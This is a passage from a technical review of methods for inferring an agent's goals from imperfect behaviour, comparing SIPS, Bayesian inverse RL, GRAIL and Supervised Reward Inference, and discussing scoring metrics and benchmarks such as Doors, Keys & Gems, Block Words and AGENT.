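Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present two mazes where the agent wanted the blue gem but made it unreachable. In one, SIPS settled on blue at step 19, when the agent passed up two keys and turned towards the first door. That inference did not change when the agent used its only key at step 21. The Boltzmann baseline favoured red over these steps, and its posterior stopped changing at step 21 because no gem was reachable any more.

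They also tested a simplified version of Ramírez and Geffner's planning method, which gives higher probability to goals for which the agent has wasted fewer steps. It had already ruled out red, but at the moment of failure it gave all three gems equal probability. In the other maze, SIPS identified blue slightly before the mistake, the Boltzmann baseline chose red, and the planning method chose yellow, the only gem the agent could still get.

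These comparisons support the explanation above, but they use only two recordings, which the researchers designed themselves. The researchers also gave SIPS a different distance heuristic in each maze. SIPS needed rejuvenation for both recordings, but the researchers describe rejuvenation as hard to tune, so they left it out of their larger accuracy test.

### Accuracy and run time

The larger test covered four domains: the gem maze (called Doors, Keys & Gems), Block Words, Taxi and Intrusion Detection. In Taxi, a taxi carries a passenger across a small grid, and the domain has only 125 possible states. Intrusion Detection, in which a hacker with one of 20 goals attacks up to ten servers, has about 10³⁰ states. The recordings mixed optimal behaviour with behaviour generated by the bounded planner.

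The baselines used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (BIRL), which here computes the value of every action for every goal and then applies Bayes' rule, assuming a Boltzmann agent. The values came from value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of a state from those of its neighbours. Three of the domains are too large to do this for every state, so the "unbiased" baseline updated states chosen at random, up to 250,000 times. The "oracle" baseline updated only states that appear in the test recordings, so it needed those recordings in advance.

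Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter, half and three quarters of the recording:

| Domain | Method | True goal first at ¼, ½, ¾ | Mean probability of true goal at ¾ | Average seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | SIPS | 0.53, 0.56, 0.67 | 0.62 | 2.55 |
| | Unbiased BIRL | 0.33, 0.42, 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| | Oracle BIRL | 0.42, 0.44, 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
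| Doors, Keys & Gems (3 goals) | SIPS | 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| | Unbiased BIRL | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 154 |
| | Oracle BIRL | 0.44, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.42 | 7.01 |
| Block Words (5 goals) | SIPS | 0.78, 0.84, 0.91 | 0.90 | 4.15 |
| | Unbiased BIRL | 0.42, 0.49, 0.56 | 0.21 | 63.6 |
| | Oracle BIRL | 0.73, 0.80, 0.96 | 0.45 | 2.12 |
| Intrusion Detection (20 goals) | SIPS | 0.65, 0.87, 0.87 | 0.87 | 28.0 |
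| | Unbiased BIRL | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,069 |
| | Oracle BIRL | 0.94, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.53 | 6.00 |

SIPS easily beats the unbiased baseline in the three large domains, where random updates seldom reach the states that matter. In the gem maze, start-up took about 3 seconds for SIPS and 55 minutes for the unbiased baseline. The methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages, but SIPS also visited far fewer states, about 2,100 compared with 250,000 for the baseline.

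Three quarters of the way through each recording, the oracle ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four domains, including the gem maze, where it scored 0.80 against 0.74. It was also faster in every domain except the gem maze. Some of the accuracy gaps are small, and the test sets seem to have contained only a few dozen recordings each, so the difference in the gem maze may come down to two or three recordings. The oracle is not usable in practice because it needs the recordings beforehand. But its scores suggest that SIPS beat the unbiased baseline mainly because SIPS needs less computation, not because Boltzmann agents are a poor model of this behaviour.

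SIPS looks better when measured by the probability it assigns to the true goal. The researchers attribute this to their model putting the randomness in the planning, so that a few actions can be strong evidence for a particular plan. The baseline's settings probably contributed too. With α at 1 and a goal worth at most 1, the best action is never more than about 2.7 times as probable as the worst, so the posterior moves slowly even when the ranking is right.

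The planning method was more accurate still. It computes, for each goal, the shortest complete plan that begins with the observed actions, and compares its length with that of the best plan from the start:

P(g | o₁…oₜ) ∝ exp(−β × extra steps)

Three quarters of the way through the suboptimal recordings, the planning method ranked the true goal first in 83% of cases in the gem maze and in every case in the other three domains. SIPS did so in 70% of cases in the gem maze, 67% in Taxi, 97% in Block Words and 80% in Intrusion Detection. The planning method took about 3 to 12 times as long per step as SIPS because it had to find a new plan for every goal each time the agent moved.

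For behaviour that is slow but can still succeed, counting wasted steps is therefore a stronger reference than SIPS, provided the tester has enough compute. The bounded planner is worth using when the agent can make its goal unreachable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that agents can't do this in most of their domains, so the accuracy figures barely measure the ability that distinguishes SIPS.

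### Agents that plan differently

In the main test, SIPS knew the settings of the planner that had produced the suboptimal recordings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also kept its assumptions fixed while changing the agent, and measured how often it ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter mark:

| Source of the recordings | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| The planner SIPS assumes | 0.73 | 0.87 |
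| Smaller budgets (q = 0.8, 8 states on average) | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Noisier search (γ = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Boltzmann agents | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Optimal agents | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Performance fell most with small budgets, but the wrong assumption doesn't explain the whole drop, since an agent that looks at only eight states reveals less about its goal. The effect of a wrong assumption is clearer in Block Words, where some agents used a crude heuristic that counts how many parts of the goal are still missing. SIPS ranked the true goal first in only 37% of these agents' recordings even when it assumed the same heuristic, so the behaviour itself was hard to interpret. When agents used the better heuristic, SIPS scored 77% if it assumed that heuristic and 33% if it assumed the crude one. A tester who uses SIPS as a reference on new data should therefore try several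 heuristics.

The human results are encouraging because SIPS had no information about how these people planned. However, the researchers let volunteers give up on a maze once its gem was out of reach, and report saving the actions once a goal had been achieved. The human recordings therefore seem to contain detours and corrections but no failures. SIPS also matches people's guesses about an agent's goal more closely than the Boltzmann baseline does, though this comparison doesn't test whether those guesses are correct.

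### Learning a policy for each goal

A researcher who can't say how an agent makes mistakes may still have examples of them. GRAIL, the system that Elhadad and colleagues tested on the park habit, learns from demonstrations with known goals. For each candidate goal g, it trains a policy π_g, a network that predicts what the agent would do in each state if it wanted g. Given a new recording, it compares the predictions with the actions:

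score(g) = −(1/T) × Σ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

T is the number of actions observed. GRAIL picks the goal with the highest score, without any planning. The simplest way to train the policies is behavioural cloning, which teaches a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. The researchers also tried GAIL and AIRL, two methods that train a policy in a simulator until a second network can't easily tell its behaviour from the demonstrations.

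They compared GRAIL with GRAQL, which learns by trial and error how valuable each action is for each goal and never sees the demonstrations. The test was the gridworld in which the agent turns around on the spot before every move. These are the mean F1 scores:

| Goals | Share of recording shown | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
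| 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 20% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Learning from examples helps most when there are many goals. With six goals and 30% of the recording, cloning scored 0.84 and GRAQL 0.57, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.71–0.96 and 0.38–0.76). With two goals, there was little advantage, and GAIL and AIRL did worse than GRAQL. When the demonstrations were optimal, GRAQL was slightly ahead with two or four goals and 30% of the recording, as expected, since it assumes competent agents. In several conditions, cloning scored higher on wasteful behaviour than on efficient behaviour, but this may well be chance, since there were only three test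 recordings per goal.

The perfect score on the park habit also needs qualification. GRAQL did no better than chance there, which Elhadad and colleagues attribute to one route whose early part fits both goals equally well. But the habitual route to the other goal starts north, away from the rival goal in the south-east. An inverse planner with exact values would easily identify that goal, and only the eastward route would be ambiguous. It should therefore beat chance without information about the habit, which suggests that GRAQL's result was partly due to poorly learned values. The researchers' maps of GRAQL's training show that it rarely practised the northern route.

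Cloning took about 5 seconds of training per goal, compared with about 300 for GRAQL, but it learns only one agent's behaviour in one grid. Elhadad and colleagues didn't test GRAIL on changed environments or on goals missing from the list, whereas SIPS can start on a new maze as soon as it has a description of it. Apart from the turning, their gridworld demonstrations all followed efficient routes, so the results provide little evidence about failed plans.

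### Learning what behaviour indicates

Supervised Reward Inference, the method of Schwarzer and colleagues, drops the list of goals. One part of its network turns a set of demonstrations into a summary of the task. Another part takes this summary and any state s, and predicts the reward there. Training minimises the average of

[predicted reward(s, demonstrations) − true reward(s)]²

over many tasks with known rewards. The network never has to predict the demonstrator's next action. It only has to learn which rewards tend to go with which behaviour, so the behaviour need not resemble a solution.

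That is how it could learn from the unfinished gestures described earlier, on which three imitation methods made no progress. In a harder version of a simple reaching task, the demonstrations showed an arm circling the mirror image of its target. A robot trained on the inferred rewards still closed 93% of the distance to the target, compared with 96% for one trained on the true rewards. The imitation methods copied the circling and ended up further from the target than they started.

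Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable network, the method learns the average reward function given the behaviour, and that a robot can't do better on average than by maximising that function. Even for familiar kinds of behaviour, the learned function may not show clearly what the agent wants, because averaging two possible goals produces a reward function that values both.

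The network needs a lot of training data. In most of these experiments, it saw 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. On the mirrored circles in a pick-and-place task, performance fell from 0.78 to 0.50 when the network had only 80 training tasks, and to 0.02 when each of those tasks also had only 100 labelled states. Some of these failures came from small errors in the rewards, which the robot learned to exploit.

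A variant called Supervised Goal Inference is closer to what a goal inference test measures because it predicts the target's position directly. It scored 0.76 with 80 tasks in the same experiment. The comparison with the original partly reflects how the robot acted on the answer, because the variant used a ready-made controller while the original had to train a robot from scratch. The variant also has a weakness on ambiguous recordings because it learns by minimising squared error. If two targets are equally probable, its best answer is the point halfway between them.

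### What each method has to be given

The inputs decide which comparisons with a language model are fair.

| Method | Knowledge of the world | Goals | Examples with known goals | Assumptions about mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPS | Exact rules and starting state | List with prior probabilities | None | Search method, heuristic, budget and noise |
| BIRL | Exact rules | List with prior probabilities | None | Boltzmann noise α |
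| Planning method | Exact rules and starting state | List | None | Penalty β for extra steps |
| GRAIL with cloning | None beyond the recorded states and actions | List | 7 per goal in the grid, 150 for a robot arm | Learned from the examples |
| Supervised Reward Inference | None for the inference itself, but a simulator to train the robot | No list | Typically 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations each, plus reward labels | Learned from the examples |

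Planning methods that look for landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true, also need the rules and a list of goals. Inverse planning in general can work without the list. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a later solver for robots that keeps a boundedly rational planner but expresses goals as open-ended programs, which can include subgoals and the order of steps.

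A language model that reads a description of the gem maze usually gets the list of goals but has to work out the rest. SIPS has a program that applies each action without error, so if the language model does worse, it may simply have lost track of a key. A tester can reduce this difference by describing the full state after every action. Whether the language model can run code also matters, because it could then write its own planner.

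SIPS has a further advantage if it is given the settings of the program that made the mistakes. The tester could offset this by stating in the language model's prompt that the agent looks only a few steps ahead, or by giving both systems recordings from a planner that has not been described to either. GRAIL gets seven demonstrations of the same agent pursuing each goal in the same grid, so a language model that gets no examples is doing a different task. Putting those demonstrations in its prompt would make the comparison fairer.

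Language models have the advantage of background knowledge about people, whereas SIPS began these tests with every goal equally probable. If the candidate words in Block Words include a common word and a rare one, a language model may favour the common one before the agent has moved a block. The tester can measure this preference by asking the model for the goal without showing it any actions, and can then give SIPS the same preference as its prior.

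## Scoring a goal inference

The choice of score can decide whether a language model or an inverse planner looks better, even when both have the same information. Suppose the agent in the gem maze wants the red gem. One system gives red, blue and yellow probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and another gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Top-ranked accuracy, or top-1, is the share of problems in which the true goal gets the highest probability. Both systems get full marks here, although an assistant could act on the second answer but should probably ask a question before acting on the first.

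Averaging the probability given to the true goal separates the two systems, but it rewards overstated confidence. If the evidence supports red at 0.6 and blue at 0.4, a system that reports those numbers can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that reports 1.0 for red can expect 0.6. Alanqary and colleagues paid their volunteers by this rule, so someone who thought red slightly more likely than blue earned most by selecting red alone. The volunteers may therefore have reported slightly more confidence than they felt.

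The Brier score removes this incentive. It adds up the squared errors over all candidate goals:

Brier = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to goal i, and yᵢ is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Putting all the probability on the true goal scores 0, and putting it all on a wrong goal scores 2. In the example, the honest report has an expected score of 0.48 and the exaggerated one 0.80. A score is proper if honest reporting gives the best expected result.

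The Brier score also depends on how a system divides probability among the wrong goals. If the true goal gets 0.5, the score is 0.50 when a single wrong goal gets the rest and about 0.25 when a hundred wrong goals share it equally.

### When a system returns several goals

Planning researchers often let a system return every goal that ties for most likely. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) counts such an answer as correct if the true goal is among those returned. A system can then reach 100% accuracy by always returning every candidate goal, so researchers also report the spread, the average number of goals returned.

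Precision combines the two. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, give each problem a score of 1 divided by the number of goals returned if the true goal is among them, and 0 otherwise. They then average over the problems. In this invented example, each of four problems has five candidate goals:

| Problem | Goals A returns | True goal included? | Precision of A | Goals B returns | True goal included? | Precision of B |
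|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 1 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | Yes | 0.20 | 1 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5 | Yes | 0.20 | 1 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5 | Yes | 0.20 | 1 | No | 0.00 |
| Overall | 4 on average | 100% | 0.40 | 1 on average | 75% | 0.75 |

System A has higher accuracy and system B has higher precision, although A committed to a goal only once. The ranking of a language model and a landmark-based recogniser also reversed between these two metrics when Gusmão and colleagues gave them 10% of the actions.

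"Precision" has more than one definition. *The More the Merrier* (2020) divides the average accuracy by the average spread, which gives A 0.25 instead of 0.40. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) uses the share of all returned goals that are correct, which also gives A 0.25. B gets 0.75 under every definition.

*Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) also reports the false positive rate, the share of wrong candidates that a system returns. In the example, A returns 12 of the 16 wrong candidates and B returns one, so their rates are 75% and 6%. This rate can look reassuringly low when the list is long, because a system that always returns one wrong goal from a hundred candidates has a rate of only about 1%. F1, used earlier for GRAIL, is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall,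 the share of true goals that the system finds.

The treatment of ties matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. If two goals fit equally well, a system that returns both gets an accuracy of 1, while one that picks between them at random averages 0.5. Both systems average 0.5 on precision. Under the stricter rule in *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023), a tie scores 0, so the system that picks at random does better.

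A method can also have a low spread without narrowing down the goals. One language model in Gusmão and colleagues' test averaged less than one goal per problem because it often returned none.

### Agreement with people

Researchers who want to model human judgement often report Pearson's r, the correlation between a system's probabilities and people's average answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues collected judgements from eight volunteers on ten recordings and found a correlation of 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for their Boltzmann baseline.

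Correlation measures how closely a system's answers rise and fall with people's answers, but not whether the changes are the same size. If people's average probabilities for red at three moments are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a system that answers 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 has a perfect correlation with them. A system also loses no credit for making the same mistakes as people.

Alanqary and colleagues tuned each model's settings to maximise its correlation with the same judgements they then used to score it. This tends to inflate every model's score, especially for flexible models. To check for this, they tried other settings, and their full model still scored highest with nearly all of them. Its overall correlation in the gem maze was 0.87, but the separate results for recordings with action slips show that it did slightly worse there than models that allowed only for action noise.

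Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the volunteers are sure of red and half are sure of blue, the average is an even split that nobody believes. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends collecting graded ratings from each person. Many of the ratings it examined fell in the middle of the scale, even though the benchmarks labelled answers only as right or wrong.

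### When the system gets it right

An assistant needs to identify the goal early enough to help. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) records the times of the first correct guess and the last incorrect one. The first correct guess may be luck. If the goal is one of three gems, a system that guesses at random at every step has a 70% chance of being right at least once in the first three steps. The last incorrect guess shows when the system settled on the right goal, which can be much later. In the paper's cooking task, one baseline made its first correct guess 23% of the way through on average and its last incorrect guess at 77%.

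The last incorrect guess has the opposite weakness, because one brief lapse near the end counts as much as being wrong throughout. Ghose and colleagues therefore also report the percentage of time steps at which the system is right. If the demonstration contains an irreversible mistake, reporting how often the system identifies the goal before the mistake is also useful, since a later warning can't prevent it.

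### Scores as a curve

All of these scores except the two times depend on how much of the behaviour the system has seen. In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026), a system inferred goals from sequences of everyday actions such as opening a bottle or making a phone call. Its top-1 accuracy rose from 67.2% after a quarter of the sequence to 81.4% after three quarters. After a quarter, it was within half a percentage point of a simple classifier that saw only the action names, and it was clearly better only from halfway on. In the same project, scoring at every step instead of only at the halfway point raised top-1 accuracy by 9.9 points.

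A curve can also expose a fault in a system. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians who each walked to one of 24 destinations, sometimes wrongly believing that others were closed. One neural network saw only the current path, and another also saw the pedestrian's earlier walks. The researchers' own model, BDIBottleneck, estimated the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from those walks before predicting the goal. They compared these networks with an inverse planner and with a baseline that ignored the current path and chose the destination the pedestrian had visited most. The table gives top-1 accuracy by share of the path seen:

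| System | 40% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current path only | 23.5% | 30.2% | 51.5% | 44.4% |
| Current path and earlier walks | 27.6% | 37.2% | 47.2% | 45.8% |
| BDIBottleneck | 31.7% | 40.6% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| Inverse planner | 30.2% | 38.1% | 67.7% | 93.1% |
| Past visits only | 12.3% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 12.3% |

All three networks in the table performed worse when their input included the pedestrian's arrival. Doering and colleagues attribute this to pooling. The networks average the features they extract from every step, so the destination is only one point among many, and nothing marks it as the end of the walk.

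Dilution alone would explain a lack of improvement better than it would explain a fall. The missing end marker may matter more, because the networks were trained on walks cut off at random points and may therefore treat the destination as a point along the way. The inverse planner improves sharply because it assumes a nearly shortest route, and such a route, once completed, usually fits only one destination. The simulated pedestrians did move this way.

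The ranking also depends on the point in the walk where the methods are scored. The path-only network is ahead of the network with earlier walks at the 90% point, but behind it at the other three points. BDIBottleneck is slightly ahead of the inverse planner in the middle of the walk and far behind it at the end.

The score at 100% of the recording shows little about goal inference when the pedestrian reaches the goal, because a program that output the pedestrian's final position would always be right. That score is still informative for a failed demonstration, because the agent never reaches its goal. Mistakes happen at different points in different recordings, so averaging scores by percentage of the recording obscures their effect. A tester can avoid this by aligning the recordings at the mistake and plotting the scores for the steps before and after it.

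The tester should also state how the unseen actions behind the curve were removed. Doering and colleagues show the first part of a walk, whereas Gusmão and colleagues use planning problems with actions left out at random, so a 50% sample may include the last action. Their set also has 429 problems at each partial level of observability but only 163 at full observability, which makes the last point on the curve less precise.

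### Chance level and the size of the goal set

A score is hard to interpret without the number of candidate goals. An accuracy of 33% is chance level with three gems but eight times chance with 24 destinations. The number of candidates can itself be unclear, as it is for an earlier model from the same group. *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulated walks on a campus map with 3,185 points and asked each system for a probability for every point. A random guess among these points would be right 0.03% of the time. But only places such as dormitories, dining halls and academic buildings could be destinations, and the paper doesn't give their number. If there were 100, a system that had learned only which points they were could guess correctly 1% of the time without looking at the path, which is about 32 times the apparent chance level.

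The Brier score barely reflects this difference. Spreading probability evenly over N goals gives a score of 1 − 1/N, which is 0.9997 for 3,185 goals and 0.99 for 100. For three gems it is 0.67, so a score of 0.8 would be worse than an even spread in the gem maze but better than one on the campus.

These were the Brier scores for three of the systems:

| System | 25% of path | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
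| HiVAE | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| Inverse planner | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.740 | 0.420 |
| GRU, a recurrent neural network | 1.536 | 1.585 | 1.456 | 0.540 |

For most of the path, the GRU scored worse than it would have by spreading probability evenly over the goals. It could still have been using the evidence. A system that was always certain, and right 21% of the time, would have a Brier score of about 1.58. Its accuracy would be hundreds of times the chance level, and its only fault would be overconfidence. Reporting top-1 accuracy alongside the Brier score would show whether the GRU was ignoring the evidence or was overconfident.

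HiVAE's scores are by far the best, but they hardly change as the observed share of the path rises from 25% to 95%. Doering and colleagues regard this stability as a strength, but it is also odd. As they point out, the beginning of a route may fit many destinations, so seeing more of it should usually help. The simulated pedestrians always took the shortest route, and the same routes may have appeared in both training and testing. A baseline given only the starting point and the usual destinations would show how much the path contributed.

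A baseline that ignores the path is often harder to beat than random guessing. With 24 destinations, chance is 4.2%, but always choosing the most visited destination was right 12.3% of the time, and 15.4% of the time for pedestrians who were not in the training data. For those new pedestrians, BDIBottleneck was right 11.7% of the time after 10% of the path, which is well above chance but below the baseline's 15.4%.

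### The true goal or a reasonable belief

Most of these measures compare the answer with the agent's actual goal. The alternative is to compare it with what a reasonable observer would believe at that point. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, give the example of a pedestrian halfway across a junction whose path fits two exits equally well. They argue that an observer who commits to one exit makes an error even if the guess turns out to be right, and that top-1 accuracy cannot detect this error.

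On a large, representative sample, a proper score against the true goals favours the observer with the most reasonable beliefs, so the two standards largely agree. They give different results when the tester selects the recordings. In the earlier example of the wasted key, the posterior for red was 0.72, and the agent wanted yellow in 28% of such recordings. If a tester used only those cases, an ideal observer would get every one wrong, while a system that always chose the gem still within reach would get them all right.

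The true goal is the right standard for comparing systems on recordings that the tester has not selected by outcome. It is also the only standard for testing whether a system's confidence is justified, because that requires checking its probabilities against what agents actually wanted. A reasonable belief about the goal is the fairer standard for a single recording, an early stretch of a path, or a set of cases chosen because they mislead.

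That standard needs a reference, and each possible reference depends on its own assumptions. If the tester knows the program that generated the behaviour, Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior. With the wrong model of the agent, the posterior can be very inaccurate. For example, the Boltzmann observer put the probability of red at 0.00006 after the same wasted key. People's graded judgements can also serve as the reference, but they include people's errors.

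A simpler option is to list the goals that are compatible with the evidence. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) scores answers by the agreement ratio, which is the number of goals in both the answer and the reference list, divided by the number in either. If the red and blue gems are both compatible, returning red alone scores 1/2, returning both scores 1, and returning all three gems scores 2/3. The system gets no extra credit for guessing which compatible goal is the true one.

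The goal an observer can reasonably infer also depends on what it has seen. Doering and colleagues tested their pedestrian models on walks that passed within 50 metres of a destination the pedestrian rarely chose. They stopped each walk at its closest point to this distractor and checked whether a model still ranked the true goal above it. Overall, BDIBottleneck ranked the true goal higher more often than the path-only network did, though not for every set of false beliefs. An observer that has seen only the current path may reasonably favour the nearby destination, so the path-only network's errors on this test are not necessarily errors of reasoning. BDIBottleneck had also seen the pedestrian's earlier walks, so its errors are harder to attribute to missing evidence.

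## Gridworld and block-stacking tests

The gem maze and Block Words are simple enough that a researcher can choose exactly where an agent goes wrong, but hard enough that the mistake looks natural. Researchers have mostly used them to check whether a model interprets mistakes as people do. They have used two larger sets of animations, based on experiments with infants, to study a related question about agents that take detours.

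### The rules and the mistakes they allow

In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent in a maze with single-use keys tries to reach one of three coloured gems. In Block Words, the agent tries to build a tower of blocks that spells one of five English words from top to bottom. Observers see the list of possible gems or words in advance.

| | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | The agent returns for a key it passed | The agent uncovers a block it needs |
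| Irreversible failure | The agent uses up a key it needed elsewhere | Impossible |
| Mistaken goal | Not included | The agent misspells the word |
| Slip | The agent takes a few false steps | The agent drops a block in the wrong place or picks up its neighbour |

Alanqary and colleagues left mistaken goals out of the maze because a single gem is too simple to confuse with something similar, unlike a word in the block-stacking test, whose letters an agent can put in the wrong order.

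The agent must build each tower from the bottom, so it places the last letter of the word first. If the list contains "cower" and "power", an efficient agent builds the same four-block tower for both, and an observer can't tell which word it is spelling until it reaches for the final block.

### Human judgements of 32 recordings

Alanqary and colleagues designed 16 recordings for each domain. The maze recordings show efficient routes, wasted keys that put the gem out of reach, missteps that the agent soon corrects, and short-sighted routes that force it to go back for a key. The Block Words recordings show efficient builds, misspellings, badly planned stacks, and slips.

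The maze data come from 18 of the 20 people recruited online, and the Block Words data from 27 of 32. The maze volunteers watched all 16 recordings. Each Block Words volunteer watched ten, so an average of about 17 people judged each Block Words recording. The animations paused at intervals (every two actions in Block Words), and the volunteers selected the goal or goals they thought most likely.

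The researchers excluded people who failed two or more comprehension checks or earned too few points. Because points depended on the probability a person gave to the true goal, the points cutoff could have removed attentive people who misread the agent. It removed at most two people in one experiment and five in the other, but it may make human goal inference look slightly better than it is.

In the recording of the locked-out gem, the researchers' full model, which allows for bad plans and slips, identified the red gem as the goal when the agent opened the first door at step 8. People made the same judgement at that point, while the Boltzmann model moved towards the yellow gem.

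In one of the misspelling trials, the agent wants to spell "pear" but stacks "paer". In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Alanqary and colleagues describe a similar trial in which the agent wants "cower" and has built "cwoer" by step 9. People identified "cower" at that point and remained confident when the agent started to fix the tower at step 17. The full model also favoured "cower" from step 9, while the Boltzmann model gave "cower" and "power" equal probability until the last step.

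The tie arises because, under the puzzle's rules, an agent that has put the "o" and "w" in the wrong order must take the tower apart down to the "e" whichever word it wants to spell. Placing the "c" on top is therefore equally wasteful for both goals, and a model that judges moves only by their efficiency can't use this one to tell the goals apart. People presumably noticed that the agent had chosen a "c" rather than a "p". The mistake revealed the goal early, since in an efficient build the "c" would have come last.

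The researchers compared their full model with the Boltzmann model and with reduced versions that each lacked one kind of mistake. The table shows which came closest to people's judgements, measured by correlation:

| Recordings | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | Full model (r = 0.87) | Full model (r = 0.86) |
| Bad plans | Full model, for both failures and backtracking | Simpler models, slightly |
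| Misspellings | – | Full model |
| Slips | Models with only action noise, slightly | Simpler models, slightly |

In the maze, the models with only action noise did much worse on bad plans, and the version without action mistakes did much worse on slips. In Block Words, the version without action mistakes did worst on every type of recording.

Simpler models did slightly better on pure slips, which makes sense. The full model can also treat a false step as the start of a bad plan, so it may give the step too much weight.

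The workshop version fitted each model's settings separately to every recording, on the theory that observers adjust their view of each agent. This gave the full model correlations of 0.88 and 0.89, a small gain over the main version despite much more freedom to fit the data. The main version's high correlations therefore probably do not depend on very precise settings.

The Boltzmann model also had an advantage that an observer watching live would not have. Eight blocks can form about 400,000 arrangements, and calculating values for every state would have been too slow, so the researchers calculated them only for states that appeared in the recordings.

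### The 2020 pilot

The maze study followed the smaller pilot by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in which the correlation with people's judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the Boltzmann baseline. The paper reports eight volunteers in the main text and five in the supplement. Six of the ten maze recordings contained a detour or a failure. The volunteers used sliders to rate how likely each gem was to be the goal at the beginning, at the end and every six steps in between.

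One recording shows where part of this difference came from. The agent picks up a key, ignores another, unlocks the first door and then has to go back for the key it ignored. People and SIPS both favoured the yellow gem until the agent turned around, and then switched to blue. The correlation with people's judgements was 0.99 for SIPS and 0.80 for the Boltzmann baseline, which still gave yellow a high probability after the turn.

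A Boltzmann agent chooses each step separately, so one whose goal is the yellow gem might undo its last few moves by chance. The baseline therefore treated the turn as weak evidence. SIPS assumes the agent is following a plan, and a plan to get the yellow gem would rarely include going back for that key.

The method that counts wasted steps had the best overall accuracy in the same paper, but it also did poorly here. Every route to the blue gem that fitted the early steps was much longer than the best one, so the method gave blue very little probability and took many steps to recover. A tester who scored it only near the end of the recording might miss this error.

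With so few people and recordings, the exact correlations mean little. The researchers did favour the Boltzmann baseline in one respect, because for the comparisons of individual recordings they chose a noise setting that brought the baseline's outputs closer to the range people used.

### Detours in AGENT

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a model predicts what an agent will do next. The method comes from infant research, where babies tend to look longer at unexpected events. A model first receives one or more short 3D animations of an agent, called the familiarisation. It then gives a surprise rating to a new animation in which the same agent behaves either consistently or inconsistently with the familiarisation.

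The benchmark has 3,360 trials in four scenarios, and two of the scenarios involve detours:

- **Action efficiency.** The agent jumps over or goes around an obstacle to reach an object. The obstacle then disappears or changes. The agent should take the new shortest route, and repeating the old one counts as surprising.
- **Unobserved constraints.** The agent takes a curved path that runs partly behind a screen. When the screen falls, it should reveal an obstacle that explains the detour. It is surprising if there is nothing there, or only an obstacle with an easier way past.

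The other scenarios test whether a model can learn which object an agent prefers, either from the agent's choices or from how large an obstacle it will overcome to get each one.

In the two models that the researchers tested, the surprise rating is the distance between the path the model predicts and the path the agent takes. The score is the share of pairs in which the surprising video gets the higher rating:

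accuracy = (number of correctly ordered pairs) / (number of pairs)

Chance is therefore 0.5. The score depends only on relative surprise ratings, so a model's ratings can be badly scaled without affecting it.

Shu and colleagues collected ratings from 300 people on a quarter of the test trials. The average rating ordered every pair correctly, and a typical individual scored 0.91. They compared people with two models. ToMnet-G is a neural network that summarises the agent's earlier behaviour and predicts its path, and BIPaCK is a Bayesian inverse planner with a physics simulator. "New type" in the table means the model had trained on the other kinds of trial in the same scenario but not on the kind being tested.

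| Scenario | One person | ToMnet-G, familiar types | ToMnet-G, new type | BIPaCK, familiar types | BIPaCK, new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action efficiency | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Unobserved constraints | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| All four scenarios | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

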